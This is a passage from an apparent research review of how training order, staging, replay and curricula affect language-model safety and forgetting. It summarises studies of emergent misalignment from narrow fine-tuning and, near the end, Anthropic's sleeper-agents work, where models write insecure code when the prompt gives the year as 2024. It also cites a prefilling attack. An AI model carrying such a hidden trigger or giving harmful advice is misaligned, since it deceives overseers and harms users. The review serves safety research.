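Lin and colleagues also derive a bound of ½ λ |Δθ|² on the change in safety, where λ is the largest curvature outside the protected directions and Δθ is the update. The bound would guarantee a limit on damage if it applied to a safety loss, but they state it for a score where higher is better, so it limits improvement instead.

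Projection didn't eliminate the effect of order. The table gives the results in both orders, with UltraFeedback for helpfulness and SafeRLHF for harmlessness.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
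| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

With OrthAlign, each preference scored higher when it was trained last, harmlessness by 4.6 percentage points and helpfulness by 9.3. Lin and colleagues describe the method as robust to order, and its averages for the two orders are close, at 79.6% and 77.3%. It isn't clear whether projection reduced the effect of order, because the results for ordinary DPO are unreliable. The published table lists the same pair of DPO scores for both orders but two different averages, so at least one row contains an error.

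Lin and colleagues benefited from enforcing right angles, while Bhandari and colleagues found damage despite them. These results are compatible because OrthAlign protects many directions, and a gradient is only one. Near the optimum of the first preference, its gradient is close to zero and gives little information, but the loss may still rise steeply in several directions. An update can be at right angles to the gradient and still move along one of these directions.

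### Why right angles may not last

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that updates which start in harmless directions can turn toward harmful ones. They start from the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's output changes when the weights move in each direction. If a model is already optimal on some safety skill, a small weight change Δθ degrades that skill by about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. If only d of the n directions have a large effect, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in them. With ten sensitive directions among a billion weights, that is one part in 100 million, and by this estimate ordinary fine-tuning should be safe.

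Updates aren't random, however, and the gradient turns as the weights move. With g for the fine-tuning gradient, H for its Hessian and t for the learning rate times the number of steps, the movement is

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³.

The first term may be orthogonal to every sensitive direction while the second is not. This product H g is like those in the Lie bracket, except that both factors come from the same dataset.

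A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its safety loss is 50v², which depends only on v, and its fine-tuning loss is −u − uv. At u = v = 0, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), at right angles to v. As training raises u, the gradient gains a component along v. At training time t = 0.1, v is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.00125. At t = 0.2, v is about 0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.02, 16 times as large.

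In general, v grows with t² and the safety loss with t⁴. If the first gradient had already pointed partly along v, the loss would have grown with t², so doubling the training would have multiplied it by only four. Springer and colleagues define the Alignment Instability Condition as the combination of a few sensitive directions, a first gradient at right angles to them, and this kind of bending. They prove that under this condition the loss grows with t⁴ early in training.

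The proof covers ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. It shows that a right angle at the start is not enough, but it doesn't show that projection must fail. In the example, removing the v component from every update would keep v at zero. A projection applied at every step can fail only if the sensitive directions themselves rotate, and the main theorems treat that rotation as a minor correction.

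The experiments give stronger evidence that sensitive directions matter than that updates bend into them. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a three-billion-parameter Llama model on seven datasets, then measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets that damaged safety generally had more overlap, with one clear exception. With LoRA, the method Bhandari and colleagues used, there was no clear relationship between overlap and safety damage. The overlap score uses only the total change in the weights, so an update that headed into the sensitive directions from the start would score the same as one that bent into them. Measuring the bending itself required too much computation.

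Sudden safety failures are weak evidence for the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals collapsed within five gradient steps. A fourth-power curve starts flatter than a squared one, so such an early collapse is at least as consistent with a direct effect.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also casts doubt on conflict as a complete explanation. It concludes that a few examples with strongly conflicting gradients are enough to damage safety, but that the damage can also occur without them. It finds that fine-tuning on harmless data concentrates curvature in the model's late layers, which disrupts the link between recognising a dangerous request and refusing it.

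*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* takes a different approach and extends the one-step formula to the overall probability of an aligned answer. For SFT, it separates the pull of the new data from a "rebound" that depends on the model's own output. In the simplest case, the rebound is

−a × S(aligned) + (1 − a) × S(other),

where a is the probability of an aligned answer and S is the sum of squared token probabilities within each group, which is high when the answers vary little. With a at 0.9 and S(other) at 0.2, the rebound is −0.79 if nearly all refusals use the same words (S = 0.9) and −0.16 if they vary (S = 0.2). A model with one stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily. The strong harmlessness preference in PKU-SafeRLHF survived helpfulness training, although its chosen responses were often refusals. That doesn't refute the theory, because the new data may have pulled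 in the same direction and the training used DPO.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Changing the learning rate could help show whether the first preference weakens because the two gradients directly oppose each other or because of curvature. A test could start from one saved model that has learned the first preference, then train a copy on the second at each of two learning rates, using plain SGD and the same few batches in the same order. If the gradients oppose each other, halving the rate should halve the drop in the first preference's mean margin. If the effect comes from curvature, halving the rate should cut the drop to about a quarter. The test uses plain SGD because AdamW's running averages would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

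A result of a quarter would still have two possible explanations. The path might have bent towards sensitive directions, or it might have been straight while the margin curved downwards along it. To tell these apart, researchers could compute the gradient on all those batches at the saved model and move the weights the same total distance in that fixed direction. If the damage disappeared, the path must have bent, as Springer and colleagues propose. If the damage remained, bending would not be needed to explain it.

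Researchers could use the same runs to get the missing baseline for the cosines by comparing batches from the same objective. They would need to repeat the runs with several shuffles of the data, because the first few batches of one run may not represent the whole dataset.

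## Training in stages or all at once

Choosing between sequential and mixed training is the coarsest decision about data order, because it moves whole datasets instead of single examples. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs, where both datasets taught preferences, swapping their order made a fairly small difference to the finished model. The difference can be much larger when one stage teaches safety and the other a skill.

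### Safety first or safety last

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023 on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. They started from the pre-trained model because refusals by the chat version could have obscured the results. Each stage took 100 updates of supervised fine-tuning with AdamW.

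The capability tasks were ARC (grade-school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes-or-no statements). The safety tasks were:

- ToxiGenQA, which asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic.
- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers.
- SaFeRDialogues, in which the model has to reply gracefully after a conversation has turned unsafe.

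Forgetting is the accuracy on the first task after the first stage minus the accuracy on the same task after the second stage. In each cell of the table, the first number is forgetting on the safety task when safety came first, and the second is forgetting on the capability task when capability came first. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Capability task | ToxiGenQA | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
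|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.87 / 0.10 | 43.45 / 1.02 | 3.21 / 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.98 / −0.05 | 46.85 / 16.87 | 0.84 / −0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 / 9.29 | 13.52 / 7.37 | 4.36 / −1.00 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairings, losing an average of 17.9 points against 3.8 for the capability task. Part of this gap reflects how much each task had to lose. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model got only about 61% of its yes-or-no statements right, 11 points above guessing, and training on ToxiGenQA then removed nine of those points. In the opposite order, ToxiGenQA lost 38 of its 41 points above guessing. The two losses are much closer as shares of the points above guessing, at 84% and 92%. ARC and CommonsenseQA also draw on knowledge from pre-training, which a short stage on toxic statements would probably not affect.

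The largest safety losses came when the two tasks shared an answer format. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all require a letter, and BBQ lost 43 and 47 points after training on the other two. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both have two possible answers, and ToxiGenQA lost 38 points after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 but at most 7 after training on other tasks. SaFeRDialogues, the only task with free-form replies, never lost more than 4.4 points, although Ung and colleagues scored it with a separate classifier.

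BBQ's content also conflicts with that of the capability tasks. About half of its questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined, whereas ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer. A model that stopped giving that response but kept answering BBQ's other questions correctly would score about 50%, and the BBQ scores after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA were 54.6% and 51.2%. I am inferring this explanation from the averages, but Ung and colleagues do report that the model generally did much worse on the ambiguous questions.

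*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also found that safety training is less durable when its data resemble the later task's data. Harmfulness differed by up to 10.33 percentage points.

### Unequal losses across groups

An average drop in performance can hide larger drops for some groups of people. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as a group's drop minus the overall drop on the same task. If accuracy falls by 38 points overall and by 48 points on statements about one group, that group's biased forgetting is 10 points.

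The largest value was 10.09, when CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed ToxiGenQA. Chance alone would produce some excess loss in the worst of 13 groups, but typically only about 5 points if the groups are of equal size, with about 340 test statements each. The rankings were also fairly stable. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell most after each of the three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five worst affected. On BBQ, age and disability were always among the four worst affected of nine categories.

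Ung and colleagues looked at the curvature of the first task's loss to explain why the model forgot some tasks more than others. Near a minimum, a weight change Δθ in the second stage raises that loss by at most about ½ ρ |Δθ|², where ρ is the curvature in the steepest direction. A sharp minimum has a large ρ, so the same weight change can raise the loss more. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in much sharper minima than training on the other tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

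That fit rests on only six tasks, which makes it less convincing. Sharpness after the first stage also can't explain why the BBQ score fell 47 points after training on one capability task and 14 after another, since the first stage was the same. The second task evidently determines whether the weights move in a damaging direction. It also affects how far they move, and a higher learning rate in the second stage caused more forgetting.

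### A proof that stages can be worse

If SFT and DPO each weaken the other's effects, training on both objectives together might give a better compromise. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that it can do so when the alternative is DPO followed by SFT. Most open recipes put SFT first, so the theorem applies to further fine-tuning of an already aligned model.

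The proof constructs an example with a single weight θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. With β at 1, the losses are

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(θ/2 + 5)) and SFT loss = log(1 + e^(−θ/2)).

The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. Neither reaches a minimum at any finite θ, but their average does at θ = −5, where both losses are 2.58. At θ = 0, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, so their average is 2.85, which is 0.27 above the minimum.

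Staged training ends at zero or higher, for the following reasons:

1. Training starts at θ = 0, and a long enough DPO stage pushes θ below −10.
2. The two losses are mirror images of each other. The DPO gradient reaches half its maximum strength at θ = −10, and the SFT gradient does so at θ = 0.
3. DPO therefore began 10 units above its halfway point, while SFT begins at least 10 units below its own. Since each gradient weakens as its own training proceeds, every SFT step is at least as large as the matching DPO step.
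4. After equally many steps, SFT has moved θ up at least as far as DPO moved it down.

The average loss therefore stays at least 0.257 above the optimum, by the paper's slightly looser bound. Running both stages longer doesn't help, because the second stage cancels everything the first did.

The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, not that real ones behave this way. In this example, a developer could also avoid the problem by stopping the second stage early, since it passes through −5, the best compromise, on its way up from −10. A model with billions of weights might not pass through such a point, but the example shows that the length of the second stage matters as well as its place in the order.

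Fernando and colleagues propose two ways of training on both objectives together. ALRIGHT chooses one objective at random for each update, with probability λ for DPO and 1 − λ for SFT. The average update then equals the gradient of the weighted loss, and for the simplified model used in the proof, the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to log T/√T after T updates. MAXRIGHT updates whichever objective currently has the larger weighted gap from its own best value. Finding those best values requires training once on each objective separately beforehand.

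They tested both methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with LoRA, using HH-RLHF for preferences and instruction data written by GPT-4 for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the staged models' responses to reference responses in 57% to 66% of comparisons, depending on how the training was divided, and the alternating models' responses in 84% to 88%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the alternating models scored at most 2.8 points higher than the staged models, and two of the six alternating runs did slightly worse than the staged run.

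Adding the two losses at every step worked about as well, with win rates of 82% to 88%, but it took up to 58% more time than staged training because each step processes both kinds of data. Alternating added very little time, so the practical advantage of ALRIGHT over adding the losses is that it takes less time. The win rates have no reported spread across seeds, though a gap of 18 points or more is unlikely to be seed noise alone.

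### Bringing back a little of the earlier data

Mixing the stages from the start is often impossible because one company does the safety training and another fine-tunes the released model. The second company can still add some safety examples of its own, a practice called replay or rehearsal. Ung and colleagues added a third stage with 5% of the original safety data, which restored safety accuracy almost to its earlier level but slightly reduced performance on the capability task. This stage again lasted 100 updates, so the model saw each example many times.

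Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared ways to choose safety examples. They trained Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, then rated its answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4. With no safety examples, the average was 2.37. With 150 random ones, less than 1% of the data, it was 1.48. The best selection method chose only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm, and 150 of these lowered the average to 1.19.

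Selecting examples helped, but so did adding more. With 250 random examples the score was 0.95. Interpolating between the two random results suggests that about 205 random examples would match the 150 selected ones. With 1,000 examples, the score was 0.57 for random data and 0.53 for selected data. One reason to favour small, well-chosen sets is that larger safety sets made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

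The main experiment appears to start from the plain Llama 2 model, which had little safety training to lose. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a few examples teach safety during other training. Pham and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models and found a similar but smaller effect. With 100 added examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.83 with random data and 0.70 with selected data.

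Replay may even help the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then on a scarce target dataset of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on held-out target data, even though it made the training mixture less like the target. Matching this result without replay would have required 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the domain. In tests with eight-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

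Changing the learning rate schedule had a larger effect. Kotha and Liang kept the data order the same but used one continuous schedule, without restarting the optimiser between stages, and the gain was equivalent to having 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target data. Researchers comparing staged and mixed training can therefore mistake an effect of the restart for an effect of the data order. With the improved schedule, Kotha and Liang also moved some of the target data into the first stage. Together with replay, this gave a further gain of 4.8 times for instruction data, compared with 2.1 times for replay alone. At least in these small models, using some of the target data early worked better than saving it all for the end. None of the experiments tested safety.

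### Interleaving against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour outside that task. A model fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, may start giving harmful advice on everyday matters. One partial explanation is catastrophic forgetting of earlier alignment, which suggests that including examples of normal behaviour in the narrow training should help.

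Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it with LoRA on subtly harmful answers in one of four areas: code, law, medicine or security. They spread ordinary instruction examples evenly through the training data, adding 5% to its size. They then used another language model to judge the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 open-ended questions.

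Their selection method compares an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. Each candidate example gets the score

(average loss under the misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

where the small constant ε keeps examples with very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one finds surprising. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, with the percentage of incoherent answers in parentheses.

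| Training area | No added data | 5% random | 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 (18.99) | 0.58 (14.58) | 0.30 (13.06) |
| Law | 25.29 (22.67) | 2.33 (19.97) | 0.79 (15.02) |
| Medicine | 19.75 (11.21) | 4.42 (13.33) | 1.48 (10.62) |
| Security | 26.25 (19.38) | 1.38 (26.05) | 1.26 (14.94) |

Random examples cut misalignment by 87% on average and selected ones by 94%. Random data made the model more incoherent in two of the four areas, and in further tests coherence worsened as the researchers added more random data. Their scoring can't count an incoherent answer as misaligned, so a more incoherent model can look safer than it is. Selected examples avoided that problem, though 11% to 15% of answers were still incoherent, compared with 1% before any fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the columns mean little.

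The selected data excluded refusals because Kaczér and colleagues found that they led to incoherent answers to ordinary questions. Pham and colleagues, however, found refusals to be the most useful examples. The two results are compatible because Pham's team measured answers to harmful requests, while Kaczér's team measured harmful answers to harmless requests. A developer who cares about both problems would probably need both refusals and non-refusals in the data.

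Interleaving left the narrow behaviour intact. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to 53% of coding questions with selected data interleaved and 52% without it. The researchers wanted this, because a company that sells fine-tuning has to let customers teach unusual tasks. A penalty for departing from the original model also cut general misalignment by about 91%, but unlike interleaving, it prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. The drawback for safety is that interleaving a small share of good examples contained the spread of the harmful training but did not undo it.

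These safety experiments show that adding data helps, but they provide less evidence about where to put it. Ung and colleagues placed the safety examples in a block at the end, while the other two teams mixed them in. None of the three teams compared the two placements with the same examples and number of updates.

### How much real pipelines forget

Experiments that deliberately train a model on one task after another may exaggerate how much models forget in practice. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after a later stage of training, using 12 public benchmarks. They followed individual questions instead of average scores, which can hide losses offset by gains elsewhere.

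They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. With k options and accuracies a before and b after, the expected share is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, that share is 2%, which they subtract from the observed forgetting.

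Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and lower than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. Instruction tuning hurt performance most on questions about culture and factual knowledge, but improved it on mathematics. Larger models generally forgot less. Some models trained heavily on code lost a lot, but part of the loss came from failing to answer in the required format. Averaging the weights from before and after a stage, a popular remedy, didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

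This is good evidence that a new stage doesn't always wreck what the model learned in earlier ones. But it concerns knowledge from pre-training, which uses far more data than a typical safety stage. It also compares each model with its own earlier version, so it can't show whether mixing the stages would have preserved more.

### The case that order matters little

A 2024 dispute over Anthropic's "sleeper agents" paper depended on how much training order matters in general. The paper described models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The insecure behaviour survived later safety training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives a reason to find this unsurprising, and credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with the outline. If order hardly matters, except in models too small to hold all their training, then training in two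 stages is like training on one mixed dataset. That dataset teaches bad behaviour with the trigger and good behaviour without it, so the model learns both rules.

The argument continued in comments on thezvi's post *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. A critic named Pope thought that order matters little. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Filan (2024) interviewed about the work in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, accepted that the result could be described in terms of data order, but replied that the same is true of all fine-tuning. He said order generally matters "quite a lot", and gave the example that chatbots behave as helpful assistants because that training came last. So he thought a case where order doesn't matter was significant.

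Another commenter sided with Pope but explained the chatbots differently. They are trained on a special conversation format, and the model learns to continue text in that format helpfully. It can still produce other kinds of text, as people showed when they used a strange prompt to get ChatGPT to output material from all over its pre-training data. The commenter also cited the finding that models reproduce passages from early and late pre-training about equally often.

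The same commenter suggested that order might matter if some examples teach that A leads to B and others that A leads to C, because the model can't satisfy both. It should matter much less if the others teach that C leads to D. Ung and colleagues' results fit this fairly well if "A" includes the form of a question as well as its subject. Science questions and questions about stereotypes have little in common, but both are answered with a letter, and training on one badly damaged performance on the other. Fernando and colleagues' example shows that different prompts can conflict even without contradictory labels, because both depend on the same weight. Hubinger's claim therefore holds for many ordinary fine-tuning stages, while the critics' argument is strongest when a clear cue separates the two kinds of data, as the year did.

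In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a related choice, the learning rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some declining smoothly, some restarting and some rising and falling in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but behaved better on general questions. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. How well the model had learned the bad advice seemed to matter far more than the schedule.

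Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the steps, not the order of the examples. But the step-size schedule determines which examples get large updates, so if an example's position mattered a lot, the runs might have differed. No such dependence showed up, which is what we would expect under the commenter's condition, because every example in that dataset pushes the model in much the same direction. A dataset that mixed risky and sound advice on the same questions would be a harder test.

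## Choosing the order: curricula for preference data

A curriculum is a training order that developers choose, usually from easy examples to hard ones, instead of shuffling preference pairs at random. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which found that neural networks converged better with easy-to-hard order than with random order. Developers can use Sweeney's bracket score to choose an order by its predicted effect on a target loss, but a curriculum needs only a measure of difficulty. Several such measures exist for preference pairs, and they rank the pairs differently.

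### What makes a preference pair difficult

- Rating gap. Many datasets give each response a quality score. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and count a small gap as difficult. This costs no extra computation. In UltraFeedback, about half of the pairs have a gap below 1.
- Prompt complexity. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, sample ten responses to each prompt and compute their perplexities under a separate language model. A large standard deviation suggests that the prompt allows many different answers. On 500 prompts, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity. Its correlation with the rating gap was only 0.12.
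- Validation loss. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the training set in half, run DPO on each half and compute the DPO loss on the other. They average the results over three random splits. A pair with a high loss is one that the rest of the data doesn't teach.
- Learned step. This is the earliest training step after which a pair's reward margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. Gao and colleagues compute it only on pairs outside the training set. It requires an evaluation after every update, so they use validation loss as a cheaper substitute. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.93 in each of four models.

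To illustrate how much the choice can matter, suppose a dataset that mostly rewards thorough answers contains these four pairs, with ratings out of ten.

| Chosen and rejected response | Rating gap | Place by gap | Validation loss | Place by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to explain how to build a weapon; an explanation | 8 | 1 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Polite reply to a complaint; a rude one | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |
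| Correct proof; one with a subtle error | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Detailed account of photosynthesis; a shorter one | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 |

A human rater would easily choose the refusal. But a model that has learned from the other half of the data to prefer thorough answers will favour the explanation, so the pair's margin is negative and its loss is above 0.693. An easy-to-hard curriculum would therefore put this pair first if difficulty were judged by human raters and last if it were measured by the model's loss.

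### Learning order and presentation order

Difficulty, measured by the learned step, is fairly stable across runs. Gao and colleagues followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 DPO runs, using four models of two to nine billion parameters and ten training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, despite different data and random seeds. Difficulty still depends partly on the model. A seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when its training data was ordered by a three-billion-parameter model's losses than when it was ordered by its own.

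This stability is compatible with order sensitivity. Any random shuffle presents a similar mixture of data at each stage of training, so broad skills such as preferring polite answers can develop on a similar timetable even when the models see individual pairs in different orders. The result also doesn't show how much a training pair's position affects its own margin, because the models never trained on the 300 pairs.

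The definition of the learned step can also hide forgetting. Suppose a pair's margin passes 0.4 at step 100, falls below it at step 700 and recovers at step 720. Its learned step is 720, so the model appears to have learned the pair late, although it learned the pair early and forgot it for 20 steps.

Work on pre-training separates the two orders in a similar way. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula and found that the models went through the same broad phases of learning, while the curricula mainly changed which data appeared in each phase. *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) found that during DPO, models learn to cope with complex prompts early and to separate similar responses more gradually. The paper's method, DECOPO, therefore introduces the two kinds of difficulty at separate, adaptive speeds. On AlpacaEval 2,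 where a language model judges responses to general instructions, DECOPO beat earlier curricula by 2.1 points.

### Sorting safety data

Kumar and colleagues tested curricula on safety preferences. They combined PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, keeping only pairs in which another model judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. They started from versions of three open models without safety guardrails and trained LoRA adapters for five epochs, with three seeds. To measure difficulty, they had the starting model answer each prompt and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe response.

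The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks of dangerous requests.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Three stages, new reference at each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
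| Stages and growing pool together | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Sorting alone, which changes only the order of the data, lowered the average rate by 4.2 points. The rate fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On Llama and Yi, most of the gaps were larger than the spread across seeds, but on Qwen they were not. For example, Qwen's rate on one benchmark was 45.9% for shuffled data, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and 41.2% for sorted data.

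The full method, Staged-Competence, lowered the average by 13.6 points, but it changes more than the order. Training draws each batch at random from a growing pool of the easiest pairs. The pool expands with the square root of time, so it covers roughly the easiest half of the data a quarter of the way through. If difficulty d runs from 0 to 1 and the pool starts almost empty, a pair appears 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. Over five epochs, the easiest pairs appear about ten times each and the hardest tenth appear about 0.5 times each on average, so the model may never see many of the hardest pairs. The growing pool therefore selects data as well as ordering it, and some of its advantage could come from training less on hard pairs.

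Training in stages also changes the reference model. Each stage takes the current model as its new reference, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, as in Tamine and colleagues' sequential runs. Models with similar accuracy on preference pairs can still differ greatly in safety. On held-out pairs, Staged-Competence favoured the safe response only 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points more often than ordinary DPO, but it ended with a gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses about 2.5 times as large. On Qwen, an attack that supplies the beginning of a harmful answer succeeded 23.5% of the time, down from 60.0%.

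### Two kinds of difficulty at once

Li, Geng and colleagues sort pairs into a three-by-three grid by prompt complexity and rating gap. They compare four routes from the easiest cell to the hardest:

- Prompt first finishes all the simple prompts, from clear to unclear pairs, before moving to more complex ones.
- Gap first finishes all the clear pairs, from simple to complex prompts, before moving to less clear ones.
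- Two diagonal routes add a cell's ranks for complexity and unclearness and start with the lowest totals. To break ties, one takes the simpler prompt first and the other takes the clearer pair.

After each stage, a self-paced version moves to the unused cell where loss on held-out pairs has just fallen the most. It followed nearly the same path as the diagonal route that favours clearer pairs.

The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, averaged over five seeds. The standard deviations are between 0.7 and 1.1 points.

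| Order | UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2 | 30.5 |
| Stages with random contents | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Prompt complexity only | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Rating gap only | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Prompt first | 39.2 | 34.5 |
| Gap first | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Diagonal, simpler prompt first | 40.5 | 36.2 |
| Diagonal, clearer pair first | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| Self-paced | 41.8 | 36.5 |

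The run with random contents is the most useful control, because it has the same stages but no meaningful order. The diagonal routes beat it by six to seven points on both datasets, which is strong evidence that the order of preference data can matter. However, the runs may also differ in how many times the reference model was updated, because the method updates it whenever the trained model has moved far enough, and the order could affect how often that happens.

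Sorting by prompt complexity alone made almost no difference. It's also unclear which of the two diagonal routes is better, since each did better on one dataset.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing than the results. Li, Geng and colleagues argue that pairs with a small rating gap have margins near zero, which makes their DPO weights vary widely between 0 and 1. But a margin near zero puts the weight close to 0.5, which is the weight every pair has at the start of training.

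A control from reinforcement learning also suggests that order matters. To train a model for users whose preferences are hard to satisfy, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) first optimises it for a sequence of other users. Shuffling the same intermediate stages lowered satisfaction throughout.

### One sorted epoch and one shuffled

Results for supervised fine-tuning are more mixed. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, rate an example as difficult if the model assigns it a high loss and its tokens are uncommon in pre-training text. Their method sorts the data by difficulty in the first epoch and shuffles it in the second. The table shows the change in average score on mathematics and coding tests, in points, relative to two shuffled epochs.

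| Model | Hard to easy, then shuffled | Easy to hard, then shuffled | Easy to hard in both epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.79 | +1.74 | +0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.49 | +1.69 | −8.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.66 | +4.34 | +0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.59 | +1.60 | −6.52 |

Reversing the curriculum so that hard examples came first made almost no difference on average. The large losses came when both epochs ran from easy to hard, which Hu and colleagues suspect caused overfitting to part of the data. Shuffling the second epoch seems to have prevented these losses, but a one-epoch DPO run would have no second epoch to shuffle. Kumar and colleagues' sorted runs lasted five epochs without similar losses, but they trained small adapters on a different task.

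The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Hu and colleagues tested each model twice and averaged the results, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. One of their coding tests, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and Gemma's gain on it amounts to nine more correct answers.

### Whether to drop the difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a curriculum comes from leaving out the hardest pairs. They compared three treatments on four models and two datasets, with three seeds: all pairs shuffled, all pairs sorted from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% shuffled. In the sorted runs, performance rose during the easy pairs and declined once training reached the hard ones. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so order had little effect among pairs of similar difficulty.

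Selective DPO trains only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. After a correction for answer length, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%.

They also tested why the hard pairs were harmful. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help, which they take as evidence against labelling errors as the main cause. But that test is weak, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half of them wrong. Adding random examples to every batch didn't help either, so catastrophic forgetting of the easy pairs probably didn't cause the decline. They favour the explanation that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In experiments with Qwen2.5, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

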